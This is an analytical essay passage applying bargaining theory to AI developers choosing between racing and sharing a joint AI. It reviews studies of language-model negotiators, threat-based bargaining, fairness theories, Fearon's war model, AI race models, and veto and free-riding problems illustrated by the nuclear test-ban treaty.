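In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle on people. They compared two predictions about bargainers who could go elsewhere. The conventional prediction treats the outside option as a disagreement payoff, so even a modest option should improve its owner's deal. The strategic prediction is that the option makes no difference unless the bargainer would really leave to take it. The strategic prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

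A preference for even splits could produce some of the same behaviour, since someone who always proposes half will also ignore a small outside option. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) studied bargainers who earned their disagreement payoffs rather than being assigned them. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, so that bargainer would lose by accepting an even split. In theory, disagreement payoffs should strongly affect the deal, but participants responded to them less than predicted. So a strong party may get less than Nash's solution would give it, at least when people do the bargaining.

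### Language models that should walk away

States and companies may also leave some of the bargaining to AI systems. These systems must at least refuse deals that are worse than no deal, and in recent tests, language models varied widely in how reliably they did so.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, bargain with each other as buyers and sellers of goods in 15,000 negotiations. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. The instructions forbade deals outside those limits and told the models to check every offer step by step. When some price fell within both limits, each model broke its own limit in less than 1% of negotiations. When no such price existed, buyers broke theirs in at most 0.4% of negotiations, but the rate for sellers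 ranged from zero for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a larger gap between strong and weak models. Nine models negotiated supply contracts, and both sides got zero if they failed to agree, so a contract that lost money was worse than no deal. The weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. The models also responded to patience when dividing the gains. The patience levels announced to the agents accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that the experimenters' choices explained.

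Negotiations with more parties and more issues are harder. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five parties bargain over a project with five issues, such as its budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes, and each party had a private minimum score, its BATNA. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the rate of agreements in which a party accepted less than its BATNA was 67.8% without reasoning and 14.7% with it. For Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning cut this rate from 45.9% to zero, but also cut the rate of agreement from 66.5% to 41.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement 94.5% of the time, and its rate of agreements below a party's BATNA was 0.5%, so a negotiator can close most deals without accepting less than its minimum.

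Training can also teach a model to close deals too eagerly. Bergemann and colleagues trained negotiators with a reward that didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal, and the models learned to favour closing. *The Art of Saying No* describes a reward that penalises any deal below a set quality, so that walking away scores better. On a task where two agents divide several items, a model trained with this penalty closed 78% of deals and got 70% of the maximum it could have got. A model trained without it closed 90% but got only 55%.

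In all these tests, the experimenters supplied the minimum. A model negotiating for developer A would have to estimate for itself what a race was worth. If it estimated 20 instead of 36, it could follow its instructions correctly and still accept a deal that A should refuse. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models also make up alternatives they don't have.

### Gaining from threats

If a worse alternative for B means a better deal for A, A has a reason to make disagreement worse for B. Suppose A commits itself to attacking B's data centres if the talks fail. The attack would reduce the value of a race from 24 to 4 for B and, because the conflict would also be dangerous for A, from 36 to 30 for A. Nash's solution now gives A 45 + (30 − 4)/2 = 58 and B only 32. A gets 7 more than it would without the threat, although carrying out the threat would leave A worse off.

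In Nash's 1953 model of this kind of bargaining, each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement, and the resulting payoffs become the disagreement point. Each tries to move that point in its own favour, even if that lowers its own disagreement payoff. The result depends on threats being binding, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, like the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt that bargainers can often bind themselves this way. If A can change its mind after the talks fail, it won't launch an attack that leaves it 6 worse off, so B can ignore the threat.

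Investing in one's own AI can have a similar effect and needs no commitment. Suppose A buys enough extra computing power to win 70% of safe races instead of 60%. Racing is then worth 42 to A and 18 to B, and Nash's solution gives them 57 and 33. If the computers cost A 2 units of utility, A comes out 4 ahead without using them to race. B can respond by spending 2 units to restore the original odds. They then return to the old deal, but each has wasted 2 units, leaving 49 for A and 37 for B.

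Under the outside option reading, neither purchase would be worth making. A's improved alternative of 42 is still below the 45 it would get anyway, and A could gain only by raising it above 45. So if the parties can stop racing while they talk, they also have less reason to build up their positions before the talks.

Some writers have tried to design bargaining rules that don't reward threats. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, criticises a rule called the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value. Under this rule, two parties maximise their total payoff in money, then divide it according to how each would do in an imaginary contest in which each tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible. Anyone who invents a way to hurt the other side gets a larger payment. If A finds a button that is harmless to A but that B would pay $1,000 to keep A from pressing,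 A can demand $500.

The CoCo value relies partly on the assumption that having more possible actions can never hurt a party. Diffractor rejects this assumption using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a wheel, the opponent could demand that this driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, we might give way to someone who has no choice but to hurt us, but that doesn't mean we should give way to someone who could easily choose not to hurt us.

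Diffractor's alternative accepts only fallback plans that each party would want to follow, given the other's plan. The plans may depend on a shared random signal, as in what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. The parties settle on such a fallback, then split the gains from cooperation equally. In the example, A's attack on the data centres wouldn't qualify, because A would prefer to race without attacking once the talks had failed. The fallback would stay at 36 and 24, and the deal would stay at 51 and 39.

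The proposal doesn't rule out every kind of pressure. If attacking B's data centres improved A's chances of winning enough to be worthwhile, the attack would be A's best response and would count. Any extra computers A bought would count too, since A would use them in a race. Diffractor also points out that there may be many such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose a fair one, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two parties. A commenter on the post objected that an agent free to choose its whole policy in advance might rationally commit to the harsher plan, and Diffractor treats the question as open.

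### Is it fair for the strong to get more?

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example in which how much two moral movements get depends on their power. Deep ecologists want to preserve natural ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to prevent that suffering, even if most wild habitats have to disappear. Both are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so if each has a 50% chance, the race is worth 50 to each.

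The welfarists and the ecologists can both do better by compromising, because they care most about different things. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists value least, such as many insects, and keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that such a deal would be worth about 60 to each side.

If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, they would reject the same compromise, because it would be worth 60 to them and racing would be worth 80. Racing would be worth only 20 to the welfarists, so the two sides could still agree on a lottery between the compromise and complete victory for the ecologists. With the race as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives the ecologists a 58.3% chance of complete victory. The deal is worth 83.3 to them and 25 to the welfarists, compared with 60 each when their power was equal.

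Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", even if we might want everyone to have an equal say. In a bargaining theory that the economist József Sákovics helped to develop, the deal similarly depends on how the parties would resolve an open conflict. They reach it through a series of partial agreements that reflect their relative power. Power can change over time, so Tomasik advises a small movement that expects to grow not to settle early for too little.

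"Necessarily" is too strong if the outside option principle holds. When A and B are equally patient and a deadlock is worth nothing, they get 45 each, even though A is more likely to win a race. In the 80–20 case, the ecologists would leave if they got less than 80, but the welfarists could keep everything above that, which makes the deal worth 30 to them instead of 25. A party's power sets the minimum it will accept. Above that minimum, its share depends on the bargaining procedure, the parties' patience, and possibly what they think is fair.

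The political philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing benefits according to threat advantage has nothing to do with justice. He asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, including how strong their bargaining position would be. A and B were in a somewhat similar position when neither knew who would be the stronger racer. Racing was then worth 30 to each, and Nash's solution would have given them 45 each. Rawls's test is stricter because the people choosing also don't know their own goals or the odds of ending up in any particular position.

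For A and B, an even split is fair in this sense, and both would accept it because it gives each more than their alternative (36 for A and 24 for B). A fairness rule could therefore select it from the bargaining range. But if A's alternative is worth 54, A refuses an even split, and B is left with a race worth 24 instead of a deal worth at least 30. Insisting on the even split doesn't help B if A can still walk away, but someone who objects to the unequal deal can try to persuade A to accept less, or try to change A's alternative.

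The philosopher David Gauthier defended a middle position in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that people should bargain from their own alternatives, excluding any advantage they gained by making others worse off. Each party would then give up a similar fraction of its largest possible gain, which for two parties amounts to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. On this view, A couldn't use its threat against B's data centres, but it could benefit from being better at building AI.

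Gauthier's argument is partly about whether agreements last. In one of his examples, slaves agree to keep serving their masters if the masters stop using force. Once the force is gone, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving. A deal that B accepted only because of a threat may likewise fail when the threat disappears. This gives A a selfish reason to accept a more moderate deal, but that reason is weak if a joint AI would permanently enforce the original terms.

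It is also hard to tell which advantages come from making others worse off. Racing endangers the other developer, so a strict version of Gauthier's rule might exclude the racing payoffs too. If the baseline were instead the 50 that each developer had before advanced AI became possible, no division of the joint AI would satisfy both, and the rule would favour a pact not to build.

### Those who have no alternative

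Future people and wild animals can't race to build AI or refuse to sign a deal, so the Nash product has no term for them and the individual rationality condition doesn't cover them. Their interests affect the deal only if one of the parties cares about them. To protect them, that party has to give up something else it wanted from the deal.

In Tomasik's example, how well the animals are protected depends on the welfarists' power. If the two movements are equally strong, the compromise would certainly protect many of the animals. With the odds at 80–20, Nash's solution gives the compromise only a 41.7% chance, though the animals would suffer just as much without it. If the welfarists weren't there, the ecologists might bargain with a group that wanted to spread wildlife to other planets. Both groups could gain from a deal that made far more animals suffer than if the talks had failed.

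The parties could instead use a random-dictator baseline, in which everyone has an equal chance of choosing the outcome alone. A person's influence then wouldn't depend on their resources, but people who haven't been born still couldn't take part in the draw. The parties could give a veto to someone representing these future people. Each party that agreed would accept a smaller share, so the proposal needs support from parties that already care about those outside the talks.

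## When does building one's own AI leave no acceptable deal?

Like a war, a race to build AI causes losses no matter who wins. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because of such losses, rational states should nearly always have some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of taking all the money. War is worth an average of 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

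More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and the war would inflict losses of c_A on A and c_B on B. If neither state likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any settlement that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, so a stronger army moves the range in A's favour without narrowing it. By the same reasoning, a developer that will probably win the AI race should demand better terms, but its strength alone is no reason to refuse every deal.

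Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Or they may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon thought indivisibility the least convincing explanation, because states can add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

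Indivisibility is also the easiest of the three for AI developers to overcome, since a lottery worked for the paperclip and staple AIs. Commitment is harder because whoever controls a joint AI might later redirect it, but both parties would still want the deal if they could trust it to be kept. Private information can make the parties so optimistic that no deal looks good enough to both. If both states in Fearon's example are sure they will win, each values war at $80, and they can't divide $100 so that each gets at least that much. Fearon also discusses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, before which many Russians thought little of Japan's army, perhaps because Japan had concealed its strength. AI developers also know things about their unreleased systems that their rivals don't.

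### How much optimism rules out a deal

For the two developers, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and a joint AI a 10% risk. Write r for the risk in a race, j for the risk with a joint AI, and p_A and p_B for each developer's own estimate of its chance of winning a race that ends safely. Racing is worth 100 · p_A(1 − r) to A and 100 · p_B(1 − r) to B, and the joint AI gives them 100(1 − j) to divide. So no division satisfies both if

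(p_A + p_B)(1 − r) > 1 − j.

If racing carries a 40% risk and a deal carries a 10% risk, a deal is impossible only if the two parties' estimates of their own chances of winning sum to more than 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, racing is worth 48 to each, so together they need 96 and only 90 is available. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, they need 84 and can still agree. Overconfidence on one side isn't enough to rule out a deal. Even if A is certain that it would win and so needs 60, a realistic B needs 24, which leaves 6 to bargain over.

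In Fearon's model, a peaceful settlement involves no losses, but a joint AI has risks of its own. If its risk were 30% instead of 10%, the limit would fall from 1.5 to 1.17, and two developers who each put their chances at 60%, for a total of 1.2, would have no deal. If sharing were as risky as racing, any excess optimism would prevent a deal. If sharing were riskier, perhaps because a compromise objective is harder to specify or because more people can steal the system, there would be no deal even with accurate estimates.

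The developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose A thinks racing and sharing both carry a 10% risk, and puts its own chance of winning a race at 80%. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 to A. B still believes that a race carries a 40% risk and puts its own chance of winning at 40%, so it needs 24. Together they need 96, which is more than the 90 that sharing offers, even though their estimated chances of winning sum to only 1.2. If A accepted B's view of the danger, A would need only 48, leaving 18 to bargain over. A deal is possible only if A puts the risk of racing at 17.5% or more.

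Developers do disagree in this way. MIRI noted in 2017 that their beliefs varied widely about how hard it is to align an AI, meaning to make it pursue the goals its builders intend. Fearon, following Harsanyi, holds that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimates, so rational states can disagree only if they know different things. He attributes any disagreement between states that know the same things to bounded rationality, meaning that the question is too complicated for them. Much of the disagreement about AI risk seems to be of this second kind, since people who have read the same research still reach very different conclusions. Sharing secrets during the talks might therefore do little to reduce the disagreement between A and B.

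Alice and Bob used their disagreement about the cake by betting on its colour. A and B can't easily bet on the outcome of a race, because a deal to share an AI prevents the race. Nobody would find out who would have won, or whether the race would have ended in catastrophe.

### When each can live with the other's AI

These calculations assume that each developer values the other's safe AI at 0. Suppose instead that each values it at 80. Racing is then worth 0.6 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80) = 55.2 to A and 0.6 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80) = 52.8 to B. A joint AI that served only the other developer would be worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 to either of them, so both would accept any division, even one that gave them no share. This is true whenever each values the other's safe AI at 54.5 or more.

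Optimism is also less of an obstacle when the parties have similar values. Suppose each party values the rival's safe AI at a fraction v of its own, and the risks are still 40% and 10%. Then the parties have no acceptable deal only when p_A + p_B > 1.5 + v/(1 − v).

| Value each places on the other's safe AI | No deal if their estimates of winning sum to more than |
|---|---|
| −100 | 1 |
| −50 | 1.17 |
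| 0 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.75 |
| 33.3 | 2 |

The two developers' estimates of their own chances of winning can't sum to more than 2, so if each values the other's safe AI at least a third as much as its own, they have a deal even if both are certain they will win. A negative value means a developer would prefer a catastrophe to the other's success. At −100, a catastrophe is halfway between winning and losing, so a safer AI gives the two developers no overall gain, and even slight overoptimism rules out a deal.

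MIRI claims that two groups' aligned AIs would differ far less from each other than either would from a misaligned one. This claim puts most developers near the bottom of the table. If MIRI is right, developers race mostly because they misjudge the stakes. MIRI quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who worried that describing strong AI as a winner-takes-all prize makes a dangerous technology sound desirable. He preferred to describe it as a reckless pursuit that would quite likely kill the people who make it.

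Others think that losing would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all human cognitive tasks, will dominate the others militarily and economically, and that coming second is worth about zero. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the AI analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner, who feared that a country only months behind might never catch up. One commenter replied that if the winners share many of the losers' values, those values will still shape most of the future. Another thought that most people would produce good futures if they controlled such an AI, but that their political enemies might fare very badly in the short term. If so, a country's citizens may value the rival's AI at 80 while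 the country's own leaders, who decide whether to race, value it at 0 or less.

Similar values also help only if sharing is safer than racing. Suppose each developer values the other's AI at 80, but both think that racing and sharing carry the same 10% risk and each expects to win with 60% probability. Each then values racing at 82.8 and an even split at 81, so they race. MIRI's argument works only if developers believe both that alignment is hard and that a race makes it harder.

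Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that the winner takes everything, which is that nuclear weapons could still protect a country that loses the race. North Korea's economy is tiny beside that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that protection, an AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test in advance, and the other side could add decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or hide weapons abroad.

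That protection doesn't help a company, and it affects the talks only if a government believes in it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

### What race models assume

Most formal models of the AI race are about whether parties will hold back without an agreement. Their results help establish the value of racing, which a joint AI has to beat.

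*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e, called enmity, is 0 for teams that don't mind who wins and 1 for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

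Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and giving up all safety would be just enough to close the largest possible gap in capability. If their enmity is 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams at the same enmity, the risk is 80%. If two teams have enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. For two teams with enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if they know their own capabilities, or everyone's. The model supports MIRI's emphasis on shared values, and it led Armstrong and colleagues to recommend merging teams. However, the model doesn't let teams choose to merge or stop, so it can't show whether they would agree to a merger.

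*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND Corporation, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first country to build AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the normal pace therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

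If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together. If the gain is smaller than c, they are in a coordination game, and each does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. When c is 10, both accelerate and get 50 each, though they would get 60 each if both held back. When c is 25, they can both hold back and get 60 each, but if each expects the other to accelerate, both accelerate and get 35 each.

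Neither game rules out a deal, because in both the countries prefer another outcome to racing. The problem is to reach that outcome and keep to it. But the coordination game raises the standard for a joint AI. If the countries can trust each other to hold back, each would compare a joint AI with the 60 it gets from mutual restraint rather than the 35 it gets from a race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race is better described as a coordination problem. Suppose that winning the race is worth W, losing control of the AI costs D, and nothing changes if neither side builds. A side that expects its rival to pause should pause too if the probability of losing control is greater than W / (W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%, and the heads of some leading AI companies have given estimates at least that high. The threshold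 doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side that expects its rival to pause doesn't expect to lose.

Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a bleaker result for the United States and China. In the simplest version of its model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose to sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation emerge only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

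### Racing at a loss

Tan argues that even a large shared danger won't stop rational parties once a race is under way. A country deciding whether to deploy its AI compares going first with going second. It suffers from a catastrophe either way, so the harm appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Tan calls the conditions under which countries deploy an AI with negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

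Firms can behave in the same way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts more into speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

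Suppose two firms each value winning at 100, losing at 0, a catastrophe at −100 and neither firm building at 0. The risk of catastrophe is 60% whether one firm builds or both do. If only one builds, the other expects 0.6 × (−100) = −60. If the other builds too, it has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so it expects 0.4 × 50 − 60 = −40. Each firm will therefore build if it expects the other to, although both would be better off if neither did.

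This works only if the risk stays nearly the same. If joining in raised it from 60% to 75%, the second firm would expect 0.25 × 50 − 75 = −62.5 and would do better staying out. *Against racing to AGI* also disputes that a rival will race whatever one does. It argues that opponents are substantially less likely to race if one refrains, and that in 2025 there was little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower may lead its competitors to slow down too.

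Firms can agree on a joint AI more easily when racing has negative expected value, because the alternative is so bad. If sharing cut the risk only from 60% to 50%, an even split would be worth 0.5 × 50 − 50 = −25 to each firm, which is better than the −40 each expects from racing. The deal would be individually rational, even though both firms would prefer that nobody built the AI.

Whether AI developers could stop depends partly on whether they can see each other stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did, though Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. Each can stop at any time but can't restart, and the danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further.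 If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are both rational, they stop at or before a definite point. Once they reach that point, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will follow.

If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each has too little trust that its rival is rational and would ever stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. More information increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but that information was about who was ahead, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to know whether their rival is still racing.

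### How good is a separate AI in late 2026?

In the models, every party has some chance of building the first AGI. In practice, few organisations can afford to try because, as UChicago Harris notes, the leaders of AI companies are investing billions of dollars in development. American export controls make a separate effort even harder for Chinese developers. For most companies and many governments, the chance of winning a race is close to zero.

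They do have a much cheaper alternative in open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. According to the research group Epoch AI, since January 2026 the best of these have lagged by an average of only four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service.

Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Open models can still do serious work. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached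 users.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on what a party wants from its AI. A company that wants to automate routine work loses little by using a slightly older model, but a government that agrees with Tan about winner-takes-all would consider the same model almost worthless. The alternative also depends on other developers continuing to publish their models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term prospects of open models as depending more on economics than on ability, and predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by training on user feedback.

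Open-weight models can improve a weak party's bargaining position even if it has no chance of winning the race. Suppose a third party, C, can't compete with A and B but could run an adapted open-weight model. On C's scale, where a safe AI that serves only C is worth 100, this alternative is worth 20. If joining A and B meant giving it up, C would need 20/90, or 22.2%, of the joint AI's effort. A and B need 66.7% between them, so all three can still agree. If C's alternative were worth more than 30, the three would together need more than 100% of the joint AI's effort. A and B could then share an AI without C, unless they depended on something that C controlled.

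## When can one party stop a deal that the others want?

If C asks for more than A and B can spare, they can usually share an AI without C. C can stop them only if the rules require its consent, if it controls something the project needs and nobody else can supply, such as the only factories that make suitable chips, or if it could do so much harm from outside that a deal without it isn't worth having. Otherwise, C's refusal only shrinks the deal, because A and B lose whatever C would have added.

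Suppose A and B would get 20 each without a deal. These amounts are in money or something else the parties can transfer to one another, so they can divide a total however they like. A joint AI without C is worth 70 to A and B together if C stays idle, 50 if C responds by racing cautiously to build its own AI, and 35 if C races recklessly. A and B need at least 40 between them, so C can block their deal only by racing recklessly.

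C can also ask to be paid for joining. If a joint AI with all three would be worth 90, A and B will pay C at most 90 minus the most they could get without C.

| What C does if left out | Worth of A and B's joint AI | Do A and B go ahead without C? | Most that C could get by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 70 | Yes | 20 |
| Races cautiously | 50 | Yes | 40 |
| Races recklessly | 35 | No, they need 40 | 50 |

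The ability to do harm therefore increases what C can demand well before it lets C block a deal. Making an essential contribution also increases what C can demand. If C stayed idle but owned the only suitable chips, and A and B could make just 30 without them, C could block the deal and demand up to 50 for joining. C would lose this power if a second supplier offered equally good chips at a reasonable price.

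C can block the deal by racing recklessly only if the deal itself would provoke C to do so. If C would race just as recklessly without a deal, A and B would get only 15 each, so a joint AI worth 35 would still be an improvement and they would build it. A and B must also believe that C would respond to a deal by racing recklessly, which is doubtful if doing so would leave C worse off than racing cautiously.

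### Forty-four vetoes

A rule requiring everyone's consent can keep a negotiating body from adopting a treaty. Countries negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. The negotiations ended in August 1996 without unanimity, according to *30 years later* (2026), a post by IPPNW, an international medical movement against nuclear weapons. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote the following month.

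The vote got around the consensus rule, but the treaty has a similar requirement that 44 named states all ratify it before it can enter into force. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 35 that have ratified. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

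Support from other countries can't make up for the nine missing ratifications. In 2012, the US State Department counted 157 ratifications, 36 of them from the required states (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification*). In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026). Tonga isn't one of the 44 required states, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to taking force. Over those 14 years, the number of required states that had ratified fell from 36 to 35, because Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

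Russia cited the United States' failure to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty as its reason for withdrawing its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2025). The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty can't take force until every state on a set list has ratified it. A state that fears its rivals will go on testing has a reason to want this rule, since the treaty can't bind it until the rivals on the list have ratified too. Without the rule, the treaty could have taken force long ago, but it wouldn't have bound several of the states most able to test.

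Unanimous consent is hard to get even when each party is likely to agree. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. With a 99% chance each, it would be only 64%. Real decisions aren't independent, as Russia's withdrawal shows, and one refusal can lead to others.

The other parties still get some benefits despite the holdouts. A worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions already exists, and IPPNW considers all the signatories to be complying with the ban. That restraint may not last. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia had threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump had also accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny.

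### Refusing in order to free-ride

A party may refuse a deal even though it likes what the deal would achieve, because it can benefit without contributing, which economists call free-riding. For example, if several developers agree to spend more on safety, everyone faces less danger, including a developer that stays out and spends nothing.

*Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) retells an example by the economists Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva that could describe four AI developers. Each has 10 units of money. A unit that a developer keeps is worth 1 only to that developer, and a unit it spends on safety is worth 0.4 to each of the four. Without a deal, each developer keeps all 10 units, because it would get back only 0.4 for each unit it spent on safety. If all four agree to spend everything on safety, each gets 0.4 × 40 = 16.

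If one developer stays out, the deal shrinks but isn't blocked. The other three still gain by spending everything on safety, since each unit they spend returns 1.2 units to the three of them combined. They get 0.4 × 30 = 12 each. The developer that stayed out also gets 12 from their safety work and keeps its own 10, so it ends up with 22.

Each developer would like to be the first to refuse. Once one has stayed out, each of the other three can block the deal, though none of them gains by doing so. If a second developer refused, each unit spent would return only 0.8 in total to the remaining two, so they would spend nothing and all four would be back at 10.

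The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will reach an efficient deal. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, objected that if bargaining is truly voluntary, people must first decide whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain with one another. In their simple model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small bargaining costs can prevent the efficient one.

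Suppose each of the four developers has to decide whether to join without knowing what the others will do. If exactly two others join, a developer gains 2 by joining, because the safety work then goes ahead and the developer gets 12 instead of 10. If all three others join, it loses 6 by joining, because it gets 16 instead of 22. The expected gain and loss are equal when the first case is three times as likely as the second, which is true if each developer joins with a probability of one-half. In this equilibrium, all four join only one time in 16, and no safety work happens 11 times in 16. There are also equilibria in which exactly three join, but the developers have no obvious way to decide which of them stays out.

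Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, summarized Dixit and Olson's finding that full participation in this kind of equilibrium becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. Hong and Lim (2016) ran the two-stage game as an experiment and found that groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly when the groups were larger. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports another experiment, which gave more support to the pessimistic view because few players joined a coalition whose rules required members to take full account of the benefits to one another.

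Okada replies to the pessimists that bargaining can continue after three developers have made a deal. At that point the fourth developer has 22 and the others have 12 each, for a total of 58. If the fourth also contributed, the total would be 64. They could split the extra 6 equally, which would give 23.5 to the fourth developer and 13.5 to each of the others. Renegotiation can therefore restore efficiency and still leave the free-rider far ahead of everyone else. In Okada's model, if the chance that the talks end after each round is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once and agrees to Nash's solution. This is less reassuring for developers in a race, who may have time for only a few rounds.

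The four could instead agree that nobody contributes unless all of them do. Staying out would then be worth 10 instead of 22, so each would rather join and get 16. A unanimity rule can therefore solve free-riding by giving every party a veto. But if one of them stays out anyway, the other three would gain by dropping the rule and settling for 12 each. A developer that expects this will still stay out. People may be less willing to settle, though. Okada cites an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, also with groups of four, in which participants were reluctant to set up an institution that some of them hadn't joined. About 75% of the institutions that succeeded included everyone.

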